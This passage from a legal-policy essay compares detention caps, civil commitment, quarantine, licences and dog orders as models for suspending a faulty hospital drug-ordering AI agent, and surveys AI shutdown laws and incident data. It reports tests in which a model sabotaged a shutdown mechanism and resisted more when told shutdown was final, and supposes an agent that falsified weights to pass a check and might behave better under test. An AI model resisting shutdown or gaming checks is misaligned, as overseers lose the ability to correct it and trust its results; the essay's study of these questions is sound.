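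The law also requires staff to document why any further stay is exceptional and temporary. Smaller secure residences run by the regional health services, known as REMS, replaced the hospitals. Neither change has worked smoothly. One man complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Italy had detained him for longer than the cap allowed, first in one of the old hospitals and then in a REMS. A judge also asked Italy's constitutional court whether parliament could leave the REMS to the regions and exclude the justice minister. In 2022 that court left the rules in place but urged parliament to reform them.

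Oregon's cap covers supervision as well as detention. Since 1978, its Psychiatric Security Review Board has decided whether an acquitted person stays in hospital, lives in the community under conditions or goes free. The board's members come from psychiatry, psychology, law, community supervision and the general public. Its authority over a person ends when the maximum sentence for the act would have ended. Until then, it can release someone gradually and recall them if they deteriorate, so they need not go straight from a locked ward to complete freedom when the cap is reached. Powell seems to have missed this system in his count in *Jones*, although it was already five years old.

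### Germany, Canada and England: no fixed end

German courts may place someone in a psychiatric hospital under section 63 of the Criminal Code if a lasting disorder excluded or reduced his responsibility for an unlawful act and makes further serious acts likely. There is no cap, and the possible sentence does not limit the stay. But since a reform that took effect in August 2016, the danger needed to justify detention has increased with time:

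- At the start, the court must expect acts that would considerably harm or endanger people, or cause serious economic damage.
- After six years, detention is normally disproportionate unless the person is likely to cause serious physical or psychological harm or to put someone at risk of it. Economic damage alone is no longer enough.
- After ten years, the court must end the detention unless it expects crimes that would actually cause such serious harm. The risk of merely endangering someone is no longer enough.

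A court reviews each case at least once a year. Someone who keeps defrauding shops because of a delusion should be released after about six years, while someone likely to kill can be detained for life. The reform makes long detention harder to justify but still allows it for people who remain very dangerous.

In 1991 Canada's parliament passed a law that would have capped control over an acquitted person at two years for most offences, ten years for a list of serious ones and life for murder, or at the maximum sentence where that was shorter. The government never brought these caps into force, and parliament repealed them in 2005.

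In *Winko v. British Columbia* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada rejected any presumption that a person acquitted because of mental disorder is dangerous. Joseph Winko had attacked two pedestrians with a knife in 1983. Under the ruling, a review board must release an acquitted person unconditionally unless it finds that they pose a significant threat to public safety. A small risk of grave harm or a high risk of trivial harm is not enough. The person does not have to prove anything. Boards normally review each case every year, but since 2014 they have been able to wait up to three years if a court has labelled the person "high-risk".

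When a court in England and Wales sends an offender or an acquitted person to hospital, it can add a restriction order, which prevents doctors from discharging him or granting him leave without the justice secretary's consent. Before October 2007, the court could make the order for a fixed period. The Mental Health Act 2007 removed this option, and every new order now lasts until the justice secretary or a tribunal ends it. When a fixed period ended, only the extra restrictions lapsed, and the patient could remain in hospital under the ordinary rules.

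The table compares the main rules. The first row describes the law as it stood when Jones was in hospital.

| System | What starts detention | Maximum length | Review | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, D.C. (*Jones*) | Insanity verdict | None | Within 50 days, then every six months on request | The patient must prove recovery or safety |
| Spain | Criminal act and likely further crimes | Penalty for the act | At least yearly | The court must give reasons to continue |
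| Italy | Criminal act and continuing danger | Maximum prison term for the offence, but none if it carries life | Periodic, by a supervising judge | The judge must find continuing danger |
| Oregon | Insanity verdict and continuing danger | Maximum sentence for the act | At least every two years, or on request | Usually the state, but often the patient when he requests the hearing |
| Germany | Unlawful act and likely serious acts | None, but a higher threshold after six and ten years | At least yearly | The court must find the required danger |
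| Canada | Verdict of not criminally responsible | None | Normally yearly | The board must find a significant threat |
| England and Wales | Insanity verdict, and a risk of serious harm for a restriction order | None since 2007 | Yearly on request | The tribunal must be satisfied that the grounds remain |

Canada and Germany can also hold a patient indefinitely, but unlike Jones, a patient there does not have to prove that he is safe. When the act was minor and the evidence of danger is weak, as in Jones's case, this difference could matter as much as a cap.

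### Reoffending and length of detention

The best evidence on reoffending by acquitted people comes from Canada. *The National Trajectory Project* (Charette, Crocker and colleagues, 2015) followed 1,800 people until December 2008. Courts in Quebec, Ontario and British Columbia had found them not criminally responsible between May 2000 and April 2005. About 17% had reoffended after three years. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the rate was 22% in Quebec, 9% in Ontario and 10% in British Columbia.

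People whose original act was severely violent were less likely to reoffend than those whose act was less serious. If this holds elsewhere, a cap based on the penalty sets the longest limits for people who are, on average, less likely to reoffend. This supports Powell's view that the seriousness of the act is a poor guide to how long someone needs to be held, but it also gives a court little reason to assume that someone is likely to reoffend because his act was grave.

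Another possible explanation is that boards kept the violent group under control for longer. People in all three provinces reoffended less while a board was supervising them. The figures do not measure how the same people would have behaved without supervision, so they are not evidence that detention was unnecessary.

Reoffending rates do help to show how much confinement it might take to prevent one person from reoffending. Suppose a court holds 100 acquitted people for three extra years, and 17 of them would otherwise have reoffended. That is 300 years of confinement to stop 17 people, or nearly 18 years for each. The figure would be lower if the court could identify the most dangerous people. Many would accept this much confinement to prevent killings, but it is much harder to accept when the crime prevented is the theft of a jacket.

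Evidence suggests that the length of detention depends partly on the legal route. The studies available to the US Supreme Court in *Jackson* tended to show that people in ordinary civil commitment left sooner, on average, than defendants committed automatically as unfit for trial. Many of those defendants never had a trial. One was 86 and had been confined for nearly 20 years when a federal court granted him relief, although doctors had found him not dangerous. His case shows how long detention can continue when nobody has to justify it again. This evidence concerns unfit defendants rather than acquitted ones, and the two groups compared may not have been equally ill.

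### Arguments for and against a cap

If two men steal identical jackets, one may be convicted and the other acquitted because of schizophrenia. The convicted man leaves prison after a year at most, even if everyone expects him to steal again. The majority in *Foucha* noted that no one had cited authority for holding a convicted man indefinitely after a fixed sentence because he might commit other crimes. Society therefore accepts a known risk from sane thieves. If it will not accept the same risk from the acquitted man, he loses more liberty than the convicted man because he was not to blame.

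Alberto Alonso Rimo, a criminal lawyer at the University of Valencia, gives a fuller defence in *Medidas de seguridad y proporcionalidad con el hecho cometido* (2009), an article on whether security measures should be proportionate to the act. He argues that a limit based on danger is hardly a limit, because a forecast of future crime can be extended indefinitely, and that people are entitled to know in advance how much of their liberty the state can take. He also worries that the new methods of prediction rely on general statistical indicators rather than on a study of the individual.

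Alonso Rimo sees a further problem with basing detention on risk alone. If being dangerous is enough to keep someone detained after his penalty would have ended, it is hard to explain why it should not be enough to detain him before he does anything. The same reasoning could also justify holding guilty offenders after their sentences end. Defenders of the quarantine model would have to accept part of this conclusion or find another reason to wait for an act before detaining someone.

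His opponents think a cap rests on a misunderstanding of what the detention is for. As Alonso Rimo reports, Luis Gracia Martín argues that dangerousness is a condition and nobody can know in advance when it will end, so the length must be open, with regular review. Jesús María Silva Sánchez objects that a cap based on the penalty turns a preventive measure into something like a punishment. Others respond to the point about equality that people in different situations may need different treatment, and that an ill man who needs care is not in the same situation as a healthy thief.

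The case against a cap is strongest when the cap expires and the person still seems dangerous. Suppose a man damages his neighbour's door because he believes the neighbour is poisoning him. The maximum penalty for the damage is one year. After a year in hospital, he still believes it and has begun to talk about killing the neighbour. A strict cap would require the court to release him because the damage was minor, even though there is now much stronger evidence that he is dangerous.

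Supporters of a cap can reply that the authorities may still use civil commitment, which Spain allows for by warning the prosecutor. This protects the neighbour if the man meets the civil test, and it requires the state to prove its case on current evidence. But it also makes the cap a weaker guarantee of release. If most people move from one kind of detention to another, the cap mainly changes who has to prove what, which is close to what the dissenters in *Jones* wanted.

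Spanish lawyers have looked for a compromise. Francisco Muñoz Conde would let courts exceed the cap, up to a final maximum, in very exceptional cases, where someone is likely to commit crimes against life, physical integrity or sexual freedom. Alonso Rimo asks what should happen if the person is just as dangerous when that second maximum expires. Drafts of the Spanish code from the early 1980s would have based the limit on the seriousness of the crimes the person might commit in future. Critics replied that this was as open-ended as holding people until they were cured, and the same is true of Germany's rule for people who remain likely to cause serious harm.

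A cap based on the penalty helps most when the person did something minor. It would have spared Jones years of having to prove his own recovery, and the risk of releasing him earlier is one that society already accepts from convicted shoplifters. The cap helps much less after a killing, when the penalty may be decades or life. The person then depends on regular review and on who has the burden of proof. The cap also can't be set without a penalty to base it on, and no criminal code sets one for an AI system.

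## Civil law: restrictions that need no fault

Civil law restricts many people who have committed no offence, so there is no penalty whose length could limit how long the restriction lasts. It restricts them because of a condition or a risk, such as a mental illness, an infection or a tendency to have seizures. A harmful act may be evidence of the risk, but authorities often impose restrictions without one. Similar rules apply to animals and objects, which can't be at fault.

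### Civil commitment

In January 1957 a Florida judge committed Kenneth Donaldson to a state mental hospital after his father reported that he had delusions. He stayed for nearly 15 years. The superintendent, J. B. O'Connor, later conceded that he knew of no dangerous act Donaldson had committed. A halfway house offered to take Donaldson in 1963, and a college friend made the same offer four times between 1964 and 1968. O'Connor refused each time. He told the halfway house that he would release Donaldson, then 55, only to his parents, although he knew they were too old and frail to look after him.

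In *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that a state may not simply confine someone who is not dangerous and can live safely outside, alone or with willing help. Even if there were sound grounds for committing Donaldson in 1957, the hospital could not keep holding him once those grounds no longer existed. The court also held that "mere public intolerance or animosity" cannot justify confining anyone.

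*Donaldson revisited* (1998), an article in a psychiatry and law journal, argues that *O'Connor v. Donaldson* was about indefinite custody, not what a state must show to commit someone initially. Many lawyers have concluded from the case that the US Constitution allows civil commitment only of dangerous people, which the article calls a misreading. The opinion supports the article, since the justices noted that nobody had challenged the original commitment. They also noted that Donaldson had petitioned state and federal courts several times during his confinement, and that no court had held a hearing on the evidence.

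Four years later, in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), Chief Justice Warren Burger considered how sure a court must be before it commits someone. Police had arrested Frank Addington for threatening to assault his mother, and she asked a court to commit him indefinitely. He admitted that he was mentally ill but denied that he was dangerous. Burger compared three standards of proof. In a dispute over money, the claimant must show only that the claim is probably true, so the two sides share the risk of a mistake about equally. In a criminal trial, the state must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so it takes almost all of that risk. For civil commitment, Burger required at least an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, because a wrongful confinement hurts the individual much more than it could help the state.

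Burger gave no numbers, but a simple calculation shows why the standard should depend on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose confining a harmless person is *k* times as bad as releasing a dangerous one, and the person is dangerous with probability *p*. The expected harm is *k*(1 − *p*) from confinement and *p* from release, so a court should confine the person only if *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). This threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad and 75% if wrongful confinement is three times as bad.

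The threshold could be below 50% for an AI system without interests. If stopping a sound agent from ordering for children does a third as much damage as leaving a faulty one running, the hospital should stop the agent once the probability of a fault exceeds 25%. The threshold would be higher in a hospital with nobody to take over the work, because an unnecessary stop would do more damage to patients and staff.

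Burger rejected the criminal standard because a criminal trial decides whether someone did a particular act, while commitment depends on experts' interpretation of what the facts mean for the future. He doubted that a state could ever prove dangerousness beyond reasonable doubt. He also expected doctors, relatives and friends to notice a wrongful commitment and get it corrected. Donaldson's friend noticed, but for years this made no difference. *Clear but Unconvincing*, an article on the case, argues that the court should have required proof beyond reasonable doubt. Burger listed about a dozen American jurisdictions that already required it, so the standard was evidently workable.

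European human rights law reached a similar position in the same year. In 1968 the mayor of Amersfoort sent Frits Winterwerp to a psychiatric hospital after he stole documents from a registry office and police found him lying naked in a cell. In *Winterwerp v. the Netherlands* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights set three conditions for such detention, except in emergencies:

- Objective medical evidence must reliably show a true mental disorder.
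- The disorder must be of a kind or degree that warrants compulsory confinement.
- The disorder must persist for as long as the confinement does.

The court added that a detained person needs access to a review at reasonable intervals, because a disorder can end. Dutch courts had renewed Winterwerp's detention every year, using reports from the doctor who treated him, but they never heard him or told him about the proceedings. The court accepted the medical grounds for detaining him but still found that the Netherlands had violated his rights. According to the Council of Europe's case summary, *Winterwerp v. the Netherlands*, a 1980 Dutch law gave patients the right to be heard, and Winterwerp eventually moved to a hostel.

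The same conditions apply when a criminal act led to the confinement. Belgium confined two men with mental disorders after they committed offences, and refused to discharge them even after a new law reserved confinement for more serious offences. In *Denis and Irvine v. Belgium* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that their detention met all three conditions. Authorities deciding whether a disorder persists do not have to consider what the person originally did. Under Spain's cap, by contrast, the original act affects when detention ends.

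### Commitment after a prison sentence

Leroy Hendricks had a long history of sexually abusing children. As his release from prison approached, Kansas asked a court to commit him under its Sexually Violent Predator Act of 1994. The Act covers people whose "mental abnormality" or personality disorder makes them likely to commit further sexual violence. Hendricks told the court that he could not control his urge to abuse children when under stress, and a jury found that the Act applied to him. He objected that Kansas was punishing him a second time for the same crimes, under a law it had passed after he committed them.

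In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the US Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to four and classed the commitment as civil. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that Kansas used the earlier crimes only as evidence of a disorder and of future danger. The Act did not require a conviction, since it also covered people acquitted because of insanity. Thomas also reasoned that deterrence could not be the Act's purpose, because the threat of commitment was unlikely to deter people who could not control themselves. To hold anyone for more than a year, Kansas had to prove its case again beyond reasonable doubt.

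An obvious objection is that a state can avoid the limits on punishment by calling any detention civil. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the dissenters, noted that Kansas considered Hendricks treatable but put off treatment until his sentence was almost over and then provided hardly any. The state had also not considered anything milder than confinement. Breyer concluded that a state that wanted to treat people would not behave like this, and that in Hendricks's case the commitment was a further punishment. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who voted with the majority, warned that he would not support civil detention if it became a means of retribution or general deterrence.

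Later experience gives the objection some support. In 2015 a federal judge examined Minnesota's similar programme, which held more than 700 people, and found that it had not fully discharged anyone in about two decades. An appeals court overturned his ruling against the programme, but not because it found that people had been discharged. However, in *Kansas v. Crane* (2002), the US Supreme Court narrowed the group that a state can commit by requiring proof that the person has serious difficulty controlling his behaviour, since the law could otherwise reach any offender who seemed likely to reoffend.

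Breyer's approach would also work for an AI system. If a regulator suspended the ordering agent to prevent further overdoses, someone should be looking for the fault and considering whether banning only children's orders would be enough. If months passed and nobody had done either, it would be hard to believe that the suspension was meant to prevent overdoses.

### Quarantine

Quarantine separates people who may have caught an infection, while isolation separates people who have it. In a separate opinion in *O'Connor v. Donaldson*, Burger wrote that there was little doubt that a state could confine people solely to protect others from a communicable disease. The restriction protects anyone the person might infect, but the person loses liberty and often wages.

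How long quarantine or isolation lasts depends on the disease. Symptoms of Ebola appear between two and 21 days after infection, so someone who is still well 21 days after contact with a patient can go home. Someone with infectious tuberculosis has to wait until tests show that they can no longer pass it on. In England and Wales, the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 lets a magistrate order quarantine or isolation if a person may be infected, could infect others and poses a risk of significant harm, and if the order is necessary to reduce that risk. Each order has a sunset of at most 28 days, and the authorities must return to a magistrate to extend it. The magistrate can also choose milder measures, such as monitoring the person's health or keeping them away from work.

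Sweden used its infectious diseases law to confine Eie Enhorn, a man with HIV who had infected another man before he knew that he carried the virus. Courts kept extending the confinement order for almost seven years, and he spent about a year and a half in hospital against his will. In *Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because Sweden had not shown that confinement was a last resort. If confinement may last as long as the disease does, a person with a lifelong infection has no time limit to rely on, so the protection has to come from requiring the state to look for milder measures.

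Under the Act of 1984, a magistrate can also order someone to quarantine, disinfect or destroy a contaminated object, which resembles the choice between suspending, repairing and deleting an AI system. But waiting provides much less information about software than about an infection. The hospital's agent makes about one tenfold error every three months, so even if nobody repaired it, it would have about a 72% chance of going a month without one. If the hospital switches the agent off, a month without errors provides no information, because the agent has placed no orders. A fixed period of suspension is therefore useful only if somebody uses it to find and test a repair.

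### Medical driving licences

Medical restrictions on a driving licence limit only driving. In Great Britain, an ordinary car licence normally runs until the driver is 70, then needs renewing every three years. Drivers must tell the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) about any condition that could affect their driving, whether or not they have had an accident. The DVLA can then leave the licence unchanged, withdraw it, replace it with one that lasts one, two, three or five years, or require adapted controls. When a short licence runs out, the driver must show again that they are fit to drive.

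The rules depend on both the condition and the vehicle, so the same person can be fit to drive a car but unfit to drive a bus. Someone with epilepsy can usually drive a car after 12 months without a seizure, but can drive a lorry or bus only after ten years without seizures or epilepsy medication, because a seizure at the wheel of a bus could kill many more people. A car driver who treats diabetes with insulin receives a licence for one to three years, while a lorry driver on insulin needs a medical assessment every year.

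These restrictions protect the driver and other road users, but the driver may lose a job or have no other way to get around. A driver who disagrees can appeal to a court. When a short licence expires, the driver loses permission to drive, whereas a quarantine order's expiry ends the restriction. Choosing the short licence as a model for AI systems therefore means placing the burden of proof on the provider or the hospital.

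The system also has a weakness, since it relies heavily on drivers to report conditions that could make them lose their licence. A provider would have a similar reason not to report a fault.

### Dangerous dogs and the deodand

Like an AI system, a dog has no standing in court and no legal duties, but a court can still restrict what the dog does. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) note that an animal's owner can be liable for the harm it does even if the owner was not at fault.

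In England and Wales, the Dogs Act 1871 lets a magistrates' court act on a civil complaint that a dog is dangerous and not under proper control, even if the dog has never injured anyone. The court can order the owner to muzzle the dog, keep it on a lead or keep it out of particular places, or it can order the dog destroyed. Under the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, a court that convicts an owner can order the dog destroyed unless the owner keeps it under control. Before sparing a dog it would otherwise have to order destroyed, the court must consider the dog's temperament and past behaviour and whether the owner is a fit and proper person to have it.

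These orders protect the public. The owner has to carry them out, and the dog suffers if the owner fails. Considering the owner is also useful for AI, because the same ordering agent may be safe in a hospital where pharmacists check its work and dangerous in one where nobody does. However, the 1871 Act sets no end date for muzzling orders, so an old and harmless dog may still have to wear a muzzle.

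The deodand, an older rule in English law, applied to any object or animal that caused a person's death. A coroner's jury valued it, and the owner forfeited it or paid that sum to the Crown, in theory for charitable purposes. The owner did not have to be at fault. Alexander and colleagues mention a medieval belief that such objects contained evil spirits. They also note that the deodand may be the origin of legal actions against property, such as the arrest of ships.

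Juries had to decide how much of an object had caused the death. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone explained that if a man climbed the wheel of a stationary cart and fell to his death, the owner lost only the wheel. If the moving cart ran him over, the owner lost the whole cart and its load. A court that wanted to confiscate "the AI" after an overdose would similarly have to choose between the ordering agent and the underlying model.

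The rule became controversial when people began to die in railway accidents. After a crash at Sonning killed nine people in 1841, a jury set a deodand of £1,000 on the engine and its wagons. In 1846 Parliament abolished deodands and gave bereaved families a right to sue those whose wrongful acts had caused a death. The deodand had burdened owners without directly protecting anyone, since the company could pay and run the same engine the next day.

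### The closest comparisons with an AI system

A provider can alter an AI system, an authority can restrict it to some tasks, and either can test it repeatedly without putting a patient at risk. The table ranks the mechanisms by how well they fit these properties, best fit first.

| Mechanism | What starts it | Whom it protects | Who bears the burden | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical driving licence | A condition that affects driving | Road users, including the driver | The driver | Evidence of fitness |
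| Dangerous-dog order | A dangerous dog not under proper control | The public | The owner and the dog | No set date |
| Quarantine | Actual or possible infection | People who might catch it | The person confined, or the owner of a thing | The end of the risk, or 28 days without renewal |
| Civil commitment | Mental disorder, usually with danger | The public and the patient | The patient | The end of the disorder or danger |
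| Commitment after a sentence | A disorder and likely sexual violence | Possible victims | Someone who has already served a sentence | A finding that release is safe |
| Deodand | A death | Nobody directly | The owner | Forfeiture or payment |

The driving licence comes first because it separates activities and depends on current evidence. The hospital's agent could keep its permission to order for adults but lose its permission to order for children until the provider proved that a repair worked. Testing could be more thorough than for a driver. If the repaired agent placed 30,000 simulated children's orders without a tenfold error, its true error rate in similar orders would probably be below one in 10,000, half the old rate. This would be weaker evidence about an agent that had entered false weights, since it might recognise the test and behave better than it does on the ward.

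Dog orders rank second because they control a thing through the person who keeps it, and because muzzles and leads come before destruction. The comparison is limited, since nobody can inspect a dog's mind or restore it from a copy. Quarantine can also apply to things, but it works by waiting for the danger to appear or pass, which is much less useful for software.

Some scholars would rank quarantine and civil commitment higher. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, use both as models for suspending future AI systems that might count as persons with a right to continued existence. A trusted monitoring system would quickly suspend an AI person that showed signs of danger, and a board of humans and AI persons would then review the case. At each later review, the government might have to justify continuing the suspension and show that no new technique could fix the problem.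 Alexander and Simon admit that restricting a system because it is predicted to be dangerous may be the most controversial part of their proposal.

Their choice of models makes sense for a being with liberty to lose, but they do not think today's language models qualify as persons. For the hospital's agent, commitment offers useful procedures, such as independent evidence and a hearing for the people affected, but it is a poor guide to how much proof a restriction needs. The *Hendricks* scheme fits even less well, since it was designed for people who had usually been punished already. The deodand is the least suitable model because nobody had to find out why the death happened or make the object safer.

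## How legal persons differ from deployed AI systems

Every order described so far applied to somebody the authorities could name, such as a patient, a driver or the owner of a dog. Authorities cannot address such an order to the hospital's ordering agent, because the agent has no legal duties to breach. Companies may be a closer precedent, since they are also artificial and courts have restrained them for more than a century. But a company has interests, an address and a lasting legal identity, and a deployed system may have none of these.

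### Whose interests a restriction limits

When a court detains a man, he loses his liberty and his family may lose his income. A company barred from a line of business loses revenue, and its owners and staff bear the loss. If an AI system has no interests, suspending it burdens only its provider and users.

In the hospital case, most of the burden of a restriction falls on the users. Suppose a doctor needs three minutes to write an order. If the agent stops ordering for children, staff must write 20,000 more orders a year, which takes about 1,000 hours. If the hospital suspends the agent completely, the extra work takes about 10,000 hours a year. The provider loses only one customer's fees, yet it may be the only party that can correct the fault. The hospital, which has the strongest reason to want the restriction lifted, would then have the least power to get it lifted.

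Alexander and Simon consider how this would change if a future AI system were a natural person, with rights that the state recognises and cannot take away. Suspending the system would leave its right to continued existence intact, because it could resume with its memory and identity unchanged. The suspension would limit only its liberty, which human rights law already allows states to restrict. Deletion would end the system's existence, and Alexander and Simon would hold deletion to the same standards as the death penalty.

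Restrictions on AI systems divide more neatly into reversible and permanent ones than restrictions on human beings do. A prisoner experiences his detention and loses those years of his life, while a suspended system would experience nothing and would not age. Since the law requires the mildest measure that works, a court could approve suspending a system far more readily than deleting it.

Alexander and Simon also say that a suspended system gives up no future opportunities, which seems too strong. If a system resumed after five years, its users might have moved to a newer product and its projects might have ended. If it cared about them, it would have lost something, even if its weights were unchanged. They accept that a suspension that becomes permanent is equivalent to deletion, which is one reason they propose a hearing and later reviews.

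Forced retraining is harder to classify than suspension or deletion. It has been compared to compulsory psychiatric treatment and is expected to be controversial. Retraining the hospital's agent is a repair, but if a system's goals are part of what makes it the same system, retraining that replaced those goals might be closer to deletion than to suspension.

There is some evidence that models respond differently to a shutdown when told it is final. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Palisade then told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again after a shutdown. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted it more. This is a practical reason to make suspension reversible and to tell the system that it is. It is only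 weak evidence that a model has interests, because a model could learn such behaviour from human writing about death.

Alexander and Simon do not claim rights for present systems. In their view, today's language models do not meet the leading criteria for natural personhood, which may include a persistent identity, a capacity for moral responsibility and the ability to keep promises. They also do not recommend building systems that would meet these criteria, and they call their proposal a "Plan B" in case somebody does.

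They see no similar problem with companies. The state creates a company by registering it and can also dissolve it, so a company has no right to continued existence that an authority would have to weigh against public safety. An AI system that ran a company would not gain such a right from the company's legal status. But they cite the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who adds that dissolving a company takes "an appropriate process".

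### Whom an order binds

A court order must be addressed to someone who can obey it and whom the court can penalise for disobeying. A human being meets both conditions, and so does a company, which acts through its officers and can pay a fine for contempt of court. An order about an AI system has to go to a person or company that controls some part of the system.

That control is usually divided. Perez lists six places where someone could stop an agent:

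- the model
- the agent's connections to tools and services
- the server that runs the agent's program
- the servers that run the model
- the processors beneath those servers
- the power supply

The hospital can cut the agent's connection to the pharmacy software, the provider can stop the model from answering, and a cloud company may control the servers. Stopping the agent in one place may leave it active elsewhere, since a program that loses one connection may try another. Stopping the agent also does not cancel orders it has already sent, so staff would have to find the pending children's orders and withdraw them by hand.

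The EU's AI Act gives public authorities powers over both systems and models. Under Article 79, if a national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale, finds that a system breaks the Act's rules and presents a risk, it must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the operator does not do enough, the authority must itself prohibit, restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system already in use. Article 82 extends the authority's powers to high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous.

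Under Article 93, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model, on which many systems may run, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the hospital were in the EU and the provider's model counted as general-purpose, an order under Article 79 could remove the ordering agent without affecting the discharge letters. A recall of the model under Article 93 would probably stop both.

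The Act also requires a deployer to suspend its own use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Perez objects that the deployer must judge this from instructions that the provider wrote, without being able to inspect the model. High-risk systems must also have a "stop" button or something similar, but it is for the deployer's staff to use, and no public authority has the power to press it.

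Article 12 of Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, assigns duties more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authority. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help put it right. The authority can also order a suspension, recall or reassessment when necessary, without waiting for the company to fail first. Perez calls this the most complete division of responsibilities in any national instrument he examined. Article 12 describes the suspension as temporary but sets no maximum length.

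The United States has no general power of this kind. An executive order of June 2026 gives AI security tasks to five senior officials but does not authorise any of them to halt a system. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to report serious incidents but do not specify what the office receiving a report must do with it. California's AI Transparency Act comes closer by requiring a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled a system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. California's AI statutes have no equally fast remedy for harm such as a wrong dose.

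The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 but not passed, would let the homeland security secretary order developers to stop a system after certain incidents. Developers would have to preserve the system's weights, so the stop would be a suspension.

These examples come from Perez's survey of forty AI governance instruments. He looked for a public power to order a halt, a private duty to carry one out, or a requirement to build in the capacity for one. Seven instruments have a binding provision of this kind: the EU and Vietnamese laws, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts and California's AI Transparency Act. Most of these provide for stopping a service or a licence. Only the EU and Vietnamese laws and one of the Korean acts provide a way to stop a system in operation.

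The survey somewhat understates how much law applies to AI, because Perez excluded laws, such as vehicle codes, that regulate an existing activity in which people now use AI. California's motor vehicle department suspended Pony.ai's driverless-testing permit in 2021 without needing an AI statute. A health regulator might be able to act against the hospital's agent in the same way.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

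Perez also studied what happened after real incidents, using a May 2026 snapshot of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. The snapshot held 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. He used 80 to develop his coding rules, then had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently read reports of the other 1,400. The models recorded what stopped each system, if anything, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

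The models agreed about what stopped the system in 80% of cases. This is less impressive than it sounds, because most incidents involved no stop, and two coders who often give the same answer will agree fairly often by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this. It implies here that chance alone would produce about 63% agreement:

κ = (0.80 − 0.63) / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 0.46

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The models agreed in only 60% of cases on whether a stop was feasible, with a kappa of 0.32. Perez resolved disagreements with fixed rules and his own judgment, and settled most remaining doubts against his thesis. He also rechecked 24 difficult or high-stakes cases on which the models had agreed, and changed his coding of five.

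He found no stop in 972 incidents, about 80% of the total. In the other 241, companies and other private institutions stopped 76 systems, agencies stopped 58, courts stopped 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34. A technical cut-off inside the system worked in only 32. Courts and agencies together stopped 99 systems, about 8% of the total.

The 80% figure does not measure how many harmful systems escape restriction, because the database contains only reported incidents and Perez's rules do not count a withdrawal after the harm is complete. In 2016 a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child. The mall took its robots off patrol within days, but under the rules this does not count as a stop. Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018 does count. It is hard to see a clear difference between these cases,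 and the rules might or might not count a decision to suspend the hospital's agent after the fourth overdose.

Perez also judged that 632 incidents could have been stopped with legal authority (506 cases) or technology (126 cases) that did not yet exist. But his rules automatically counted deepfakes and similar content as lacking legal authority, so the result depends heavily on that classification. In 30 of the 35 cases involving agentic systems, which act over several steps with little supervision, the technology was missing, so a new legal power would not have been enough. The hospital's agent is easier to stop because the hospital can disconnect it from the pharmacy software.

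### What counts as the same system

A human being remains the same person while serving a sentence, and a company remains the same entity even if all its employees leave, because the law maintains its identity through registration. Nothing comparable fixes the identity of a deployed AI system. The provider can copy it, fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose), release a new version or change its name. If a regulator bans "version 4" from ordering for children, the provider could sell version 4.1 with the same fault the next day.

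Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law needs. Thin identity connects each action of an AI system to a human being or company that can answer for it. Thick identity divides AI systems into lasting units, each with its own coherent goals, so that a penalty affects the system that misbehaved.

They explain the need for thick identity with twins called Anna and Betty. If Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves, and Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If each twin is instead satisfied as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will happily confess to what Betty did, and the law has to treat them as one agent. Copies of an AI system could resemble either pair of twins. It is hard to tell which, because a task may involve many short-lived copies or models from several companies, and nobody can reliably read a model's goals from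 its weights.

To prevent harm, an authority always needs thin identity, because it has to know where to send the order. It needs thick identity mainly if it wants to deter the system. Otherwise, the most important question is which systems share the fault. If the fault lies in a tool that converts children's weights, a different model that uses the tool may make the same errors, while the letter writer is safe. If the fault lies in the model's parameters, every version fine-tuned from them is suspect until someone tests it on children's orders. If the agent entered false weights to get past a check, its training also matters, because other models trained with the same rewards may have learned to do the same.

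### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose to solve both identity problems with the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which they also rely on to make fines work. Its human owners would have to disclose their ownership, and every action it took with legal effect, such as signing a contract, would need a secure digital certificate. The AI system in charge could give other systems limited permission to use the certificate. The certificate would lead back to the owners no matter how many copies or models worked on a task, and this link provides thin identity.

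They expect thick identity to emerge over time. The systems running an A-corp would depend on its assets, so they would share control only with systems that had the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would lose their assets and fail. Those that survived would behave much like single agents, even if all their parts had changed.

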